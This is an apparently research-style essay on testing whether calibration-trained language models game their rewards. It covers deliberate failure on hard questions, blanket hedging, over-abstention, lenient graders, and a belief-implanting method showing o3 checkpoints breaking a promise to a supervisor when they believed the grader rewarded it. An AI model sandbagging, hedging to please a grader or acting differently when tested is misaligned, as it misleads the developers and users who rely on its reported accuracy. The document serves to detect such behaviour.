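Both abstainers are equally accurate on the questions they attempt. The forced-answer test separates them because the first would have lost points by answering the questions it declined, while the second would have gained some.

### Accuracy by difficulty

Deliberate failure lowers accuracy, so a direct check is to train a second model on correctness alone, with the same questions and amount of training, and compare the two models' accuracy. Wu and colleagues require that a calibrated model, when it answers every question, be at least as accurate as one trained in the standard way.

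Overall accuracy can hide a model's deliberate failure on hard questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Training raises accuracy on the easy questions from 90% to 98%, but the model starts failing the hard ones on purpose, and its accuracy on them falls from 30% to 0%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 78.0% to 78.4%. Only a breakdown by difficulty would show the drop on the hard questions. Tan and colleagues report that this kind of selective failure occurs on practical datasets.

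The difficulty labels must not come from the trained model's own results. Otherwise, every question it could have answered correctly but didn't counts as hard, and its failures look natural. The labels can instead come from the model's accuracy before training, or from the correctness-only model's accuracy on a separate set of attempts.

A drop in accuracy can have a cause other than gaming. Damani and colleagues trained one mathematics model with a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. On datasets unlike its training data, it got 43.8% right, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on correctness alone. They suspect that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew. Its calibration supports this explanation, because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers at 0% confidence makes no calibration error on them, while this one had an expected calibration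 error (ECE) of 0.18. A model trained with the same reward but without the supervised stage got 50.9% right, much closer to the correctness-only model.

A milder drop on hard questions may also mean that the reward gave the model little incentive to improve on them. Reading the replies can help, since "Unknown, confidence 0%" looks different from a sincere but wrong attempt.

A model that abstains more on harder questions may still abstain too often. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, so it could tell them apart. The second abstainer in the example also declines more of the hard questions (100%, against 80% of easy ones), yet it is far too cautious.

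### A constant-confidence baseline

A tester can detect blanket hedging by comparing the model's Brier score with the score it would have gotten by always reporting its own average accuracy. If that accuracy is a, the constant report scores a(1 − a). The hedger in the example gets exactly this score, 0.24, and the honest model improves on it by 38%.

Applying this baseline to the published results of Damani and colleagues gives the following figures.

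| Test and training reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant report | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.233 | none |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.235 | 11% |
| Mathematics, correctness plus Brier | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.198 | 14% |
| Mathematics, the same after a supervised stage | 72.2% | 0.14 | 0.201 | 30% |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 and ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. A model that always reported 62% confidence would have achieved about five sixths of the improvement in Brier score and all of the improvement in ECE. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 shows that the trained model learned more than that. The fall in ECE is more striking, but it is poor evidence that the model learned anything beyond a constant answer.

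The mathematics figures are averages over three datasets, which makes the baseline of a single constant confidence level too easy to beat. A model could beat it without judging any individual answer, by reporting one confidence level for school word problems and a lower one for competition problems. A stricter test uses a separate constant for each dataset, or for each type of question that a model could easily recognize.

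A model that fails deliberately passes the test easily. The one in the example is 45% accurate, so the constant report would score 0.248. The model's actual score is 0.045, which is 82% better.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how often answers are wrong when users accept only those with the highest confidence. The tester sorts the answers by confidence, accepts a share of them from the top, and records the error rate among them. Repeating this for every share gives the curve, and a smaller area under it is better. The table gives three points on each curve in the example, with ties broken at random.

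| Share accepted | Honest | Blanket hedging | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% wrong | 40% wrong | 10% wrong |
| 75% | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% wrong |
| 100% | 40% wrong | 40% wrong | 55% wrong |
| Area under the curve | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The area under the curve ranks the honest model first, which neither the Brier score nor AUROC did. The difference comes from the right-hand end of the curve, which includes the answers that the failing model threw away. A tester who stopped at 50% coverage could not tell the two models apart.

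The area mixes accuracy with the quality of a model's confidence, so a more accurate model gets a lower curve even if its confidence is useless. Subtracting the smallest area that any model with the same accuracy could reach, an obvious correction, again ranks the deliberately failing model first, with 0.05 against the honest model's 0.10.

Any measure that compares a model with its own accuracy has this problem, including the one Wu and colleagues use for their main result. They take the ratio of right to wrong answers that a model gives, averaged over all thresholds, and divide it by the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of this figure was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. In the 100-question example, the honest model's ratio doubles, from 1.5 to 3, while the failing model's rises elevenfold, from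 0.82 to 9, mainly because it starts so low. The result of Wu and colleagues is still sound, but only because their model was also more accurate than the version trained on correctness alone.

The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so a model that reports 99% on easy questions and 98% on hard ones gets the same curve as the honest model. Tan and colleagues point out that the area under the curve isn't a proper score, so using it as a training reward doesn't necessarily push a model to report its true probability.

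### Varying the stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues want designers to change the scoring of established benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Their suggested prompt states an abstention threshold t and the matching penalty for a mistake. Asking the same questions with several values of t shows whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

The next table gives the number of questions answered and, in brackets, the share answered correctly. The "fixed habit" column shows the second abstainer from the example. The model in the last column declines more questions as t rises but picks them at random.

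| Stated threshold | Honest | Fixed habit | Random caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (60%) | 10 (90%) | 100 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 50 (90%) | 10 (90%) | 50 (60%) |
| 0.8 | 50 (90%) | 10 (90%) | 20 (60%) |
| 0.95 | 0 | 10 (90%) | 5 (60%) |

The fixed habit is easy to see, but random caution is harder to spot because coverage falls much as it should. Wu and colleagues therefore also require a model's accuracy on the questions it answers to exceed the stated threshold. Random caution fails this test at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95.

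A model may ignore the stated penalty because it hasn't learned to turn a number in the prompt into a decision, rather than because it is gaming the reward. This is probably true of the released models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested and the model that Wu and colleagues trained on stated thresholds. Passing this test also doesn't show whether a model's training reward was any good, because a model that responds perfectly to stated payoffs would respond just as well to badly chosen ones.

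A developer who has trained several models with different penalties can score each model under every penalty. If model B scores higher than model A under the penalty A was trained on, A's caution reflects incomplete training rather than a successful exploit. Mohamadi and colleagues ran this test on five mathematics models. The model trained on the matching penalty scored highest in three of the five cases, and models trained on neighbouring penalties were close competitors in the other two.

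### Forced answers and luck

A forced-answer test needs enough attempts to rule out luck. Suppose a model declines a question when the threshold is 50%, then gets it right in 8 of 10 forced attempts. This does not prove over-abstention, because a model with a success rate of 49% would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound on the model's true success rate. The bound is the rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a 5% chance of occurring. It is about 49% for 8 right answers out of 10, and about 72% for 80 out of 100. Only the second result makes it reasonably certain that the model should have answered.

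Che and colleagues applied this bound to answers they forced from their small models that had stopped answering. For 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions in the three runs, the bound stayed above the abstention threshold at every checkpoint they tested. If every question had been exactly at the threshold, about 25 would have passed any one check by chance.

Forcing one answer to each declined question and pooling the results takes less compute, but it can miss a lot of over-abstention. The second abstainer in the example would get about 51 of its 90 declined questions right. The lower bound on that accuracy is 47%, which is too low to establish over-abstention even though the model declines four fifths of the questions it can reliably answer. Ten attempts at each question would raise the pooled bound to about 54%.

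Pooling questions can hide needless abstentions on easy questions among abstentions on hard ones. Wu and colleagues require that a model could have correctly answered fewer than 50% of the questions it declines. If a model would get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, it can decline all 50 hard questions and 24 easy ones and still meet this requirement. A 25th easy question would bring the share to exactly 50%, or 37.5 expected right answers out of 75. Testing each question separately avoids this problem. In 20 attempts at an easy question, the model would typically be right 18 times, which gives a lower bound of 72% on its accuracy, well above the 50% limit.

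### Whether a forced answer measures knowledge

Forcing a model to answer after it abstains can overstate what it withheld. When Mohamadi and colleagues' model could retry puzzles it had abandoned, it solved most of them, so a forced answer from a fresh start would credit it with solutions it hadn't found when it abstained. Kumaran's experiment avoided this by recording each answer before letting the model withhold it. The tester then knows exactly which answer the model withheld, but the procedure changes the task, because a model that must answer first may respond to uncertainty differently from one that can abstain immediately.

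Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also inflate the result. This is a serious problem for a claim that the model was hiding something it knew, but not for deciding whether abstaining lowered the score under the stated rule, since a lucky guess earns a full point.

Forced answers can also understate a model's knowledge. A model that has learned to fail deliberately may keep failing when it can't abstain, and one that has rarely answered for thousands of training steps may have lost some of its ability. Testing the correctness-only model, or an earlier checkpoint of the abstaining model, on the declined questions gives a second estimate. If that model gets 60% of them right and the abstaining model gets 20% when forced, the abstaining model has either lost the ability to answer them or is failing deliberately, and the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain its abstentions.

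Giving a model the option to abstain can change its behaviour before any confidence reward is involved. Che and colleagues found that, at the start of training, their 7-billion-parameter model attempted 91% of the questions it could answer when the prompt didn't mention abstaining and 51% when it did. A tester who skipped this comparison might blame the reward for caution that the prompt had caused.

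### Adding up confidence in rival answers

Some checks need no answer key, so they are useful on questions nobody has solved. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should total no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added the averages. If a model names Lyon, Marseille and Nice in three replies, each with 60% confidence, the total is 180%, so at least one of the figures is too high.

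On HotpotQA, the totals for the model trained on correctness plus Brier clustered tightly around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did. The check therefore detected overconfidence that was not apparent from the good results on HotpotQA.

The test can't show whether a model is underconfident, since a total confidence of 40% might mean that the model is hedging or that it hasn't yet named the most likely answer. A model that fails deliberately passes with a total of zero. A model that always gives the same answer with 100% confidence also passes, and reinforcement learning may push models toward this behavior by making their replies less varied.

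Damani and colleagues also kept an answer fixed and had the model reassess its confidence several times. The scores usually varied little, which the researchers consider desirable consistency. But a model that gave every answer the same hedged score would show no variation at all, so stability can't distinguish honest confidence from a default score.

### Relevance filters and new graders

For long answers, the corresponding checks are to give no credit for filler and to change the grader. In the earlier example of the painter's biography, the version with only easy claims and filler had a precision of 95%. If its ten general statements about painting earn no credit but still count as claims, its precision drops to 45%, below the full biography's 60%. But the short version without filler keeps its 90%. A relevance filter should therefore be combined with a count of relevant facts, or answers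 that leave out everything difficult will still score higher.

Evaluators disagree about whether such filters are worth having. Amatya and colleagues report that SAFE, a program for checking long answers, includes a relevance check, and that VeriScore's developers later criticized that check for throwing out many claims worth verifying.

A grader that was not used in training can show whether a model learned the task or just what its original grader rewards. Amatya and colleagues also tested their five factuality methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by about 25 points for the model trained with FAITH and about 18 points for the model trained with the reward of Chen and colleagues. Precision on long answers, which the reward of Chen and colleagues measures, did not reveal such a loss.

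But graders differ in strictness, so a lower score from a new grader doesn't by itself show gaming. In the same study, changing the judge, the source of evidence or the target number of facts affected the results more than any of the training methods did. A useful test compares the trained and untrained models under each grader. If training raises the score by 20 points under the old grader and not at all under the new one, the model has probably learned something specific to the old grader.

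A lenient grader also raises the confidence that earns a model the most reward. Suppose a model's vague answers are right 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The grader then passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the answers, so under a Brier reward the best confidence to report is 44%. A model that reports 44% will look perfectly calibrated under this grader, but overconfident by 14 points under a strict one. Che and colleagues restrict their claims to answers that a program can mark, because a judge that gives credit for hedged text weakens the guarantee of a proper scoring rule.

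### Whether a model could game the tests

Once a developer uses a test to choose between models, training selects for passing that test. One such test requires that a model be able to answer fewer than half of the questions it declines. The second abstainer fails because it answers 51 of its 90 declined questions correctly when forced. If it got ten of those 51 wrong instead, its share would fall to 46% and its abstentions would look justified. A developer who kept whichever checkpoint passed could select such a model even if neither the developer nor the model had planned it. Comparing the forced answers with those of a correctness-only model would expose the ten wrong answers, as long as the developer had not also selected on that comparison.

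A capable model might also recognize a test and behave differently in it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from prompts in which a grader's stated preference conflicts with that of users. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they show that this behavior can happen but not how often.

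If a prompt announces a heavy penalty for errors, a model could infer that someone is checking whether it will be cautious, and abstain for that reason. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it does when no penalty is mentioned.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of the tests so far can show why a model hedges. A model that hedges out of habit can give the same answers as one that hedges because it expects a grader to approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a shorter account of the same work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers change what the model believes its grader wants and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

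They do this by training the model further on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where some invented fact is true. They generate about 4,600 documents for each world. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on that information, since the model might copy the example. The prompt in the later test contains nothing about the grader, so the model has less reason to suspect a trap.

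If a model adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it, this doesn't show that the model is following the grader, because it may have assumed that users like the style too, as happened in early experiments. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. The first copy learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the second learns the reverse. The grader gap is the rate of style A in the first copy minus the rate in the second. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse.

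Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the right party each time. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

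They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. Half the copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other half had learned the reverse. At a late checkpoint, the first group broke the promise 87% of the time and the second group 9%. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

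Reading the model's reasoning would have been simpler but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues report that, in tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final action targeted the grader in 39% to 42%.

These experiments concern coding style and honesty, and applying their method to confidence is a proposal. One copy of a model could learn that its grader wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right, while users want any answer that is at least 50% likely to be right. The other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then receive questions that the model gets right about 70% of the time, with permission to abstain and no mention of scoring.

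| What the copy believes | A model that follows users | A model that follows the grader | A model that abstains out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader wants 90%, users want 50% | answers | abstains | abstains |
| Grader wants 50%, users want 90% | abstains | answers | abstains |

The chance of success on each question must fall between the two thresholds, because all parties would agree about a question with a 20% or 95% chance. The tester would also need to force both copies to answer, to check that the extra training had not changed what the model knows. Documents about caution might make both copies more cautious, much as each belief made the early o3 checkpoint break fewer promises than before, but comparing the two copies cancels a shift that affects them equally.

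A clear gap in favour of the grader would be good evidence that the model adjusts its hedging to what it thinks earns reward. A gap near zero would be much harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and models sometimes failed to use an implanted belief that they could state when asked. Even a true zero would not show that the reward is sound. A flawed reward could have taught the model to abstain whatever it believes about the grader. That model would show no gap but would still withhold answers it could have given its users.
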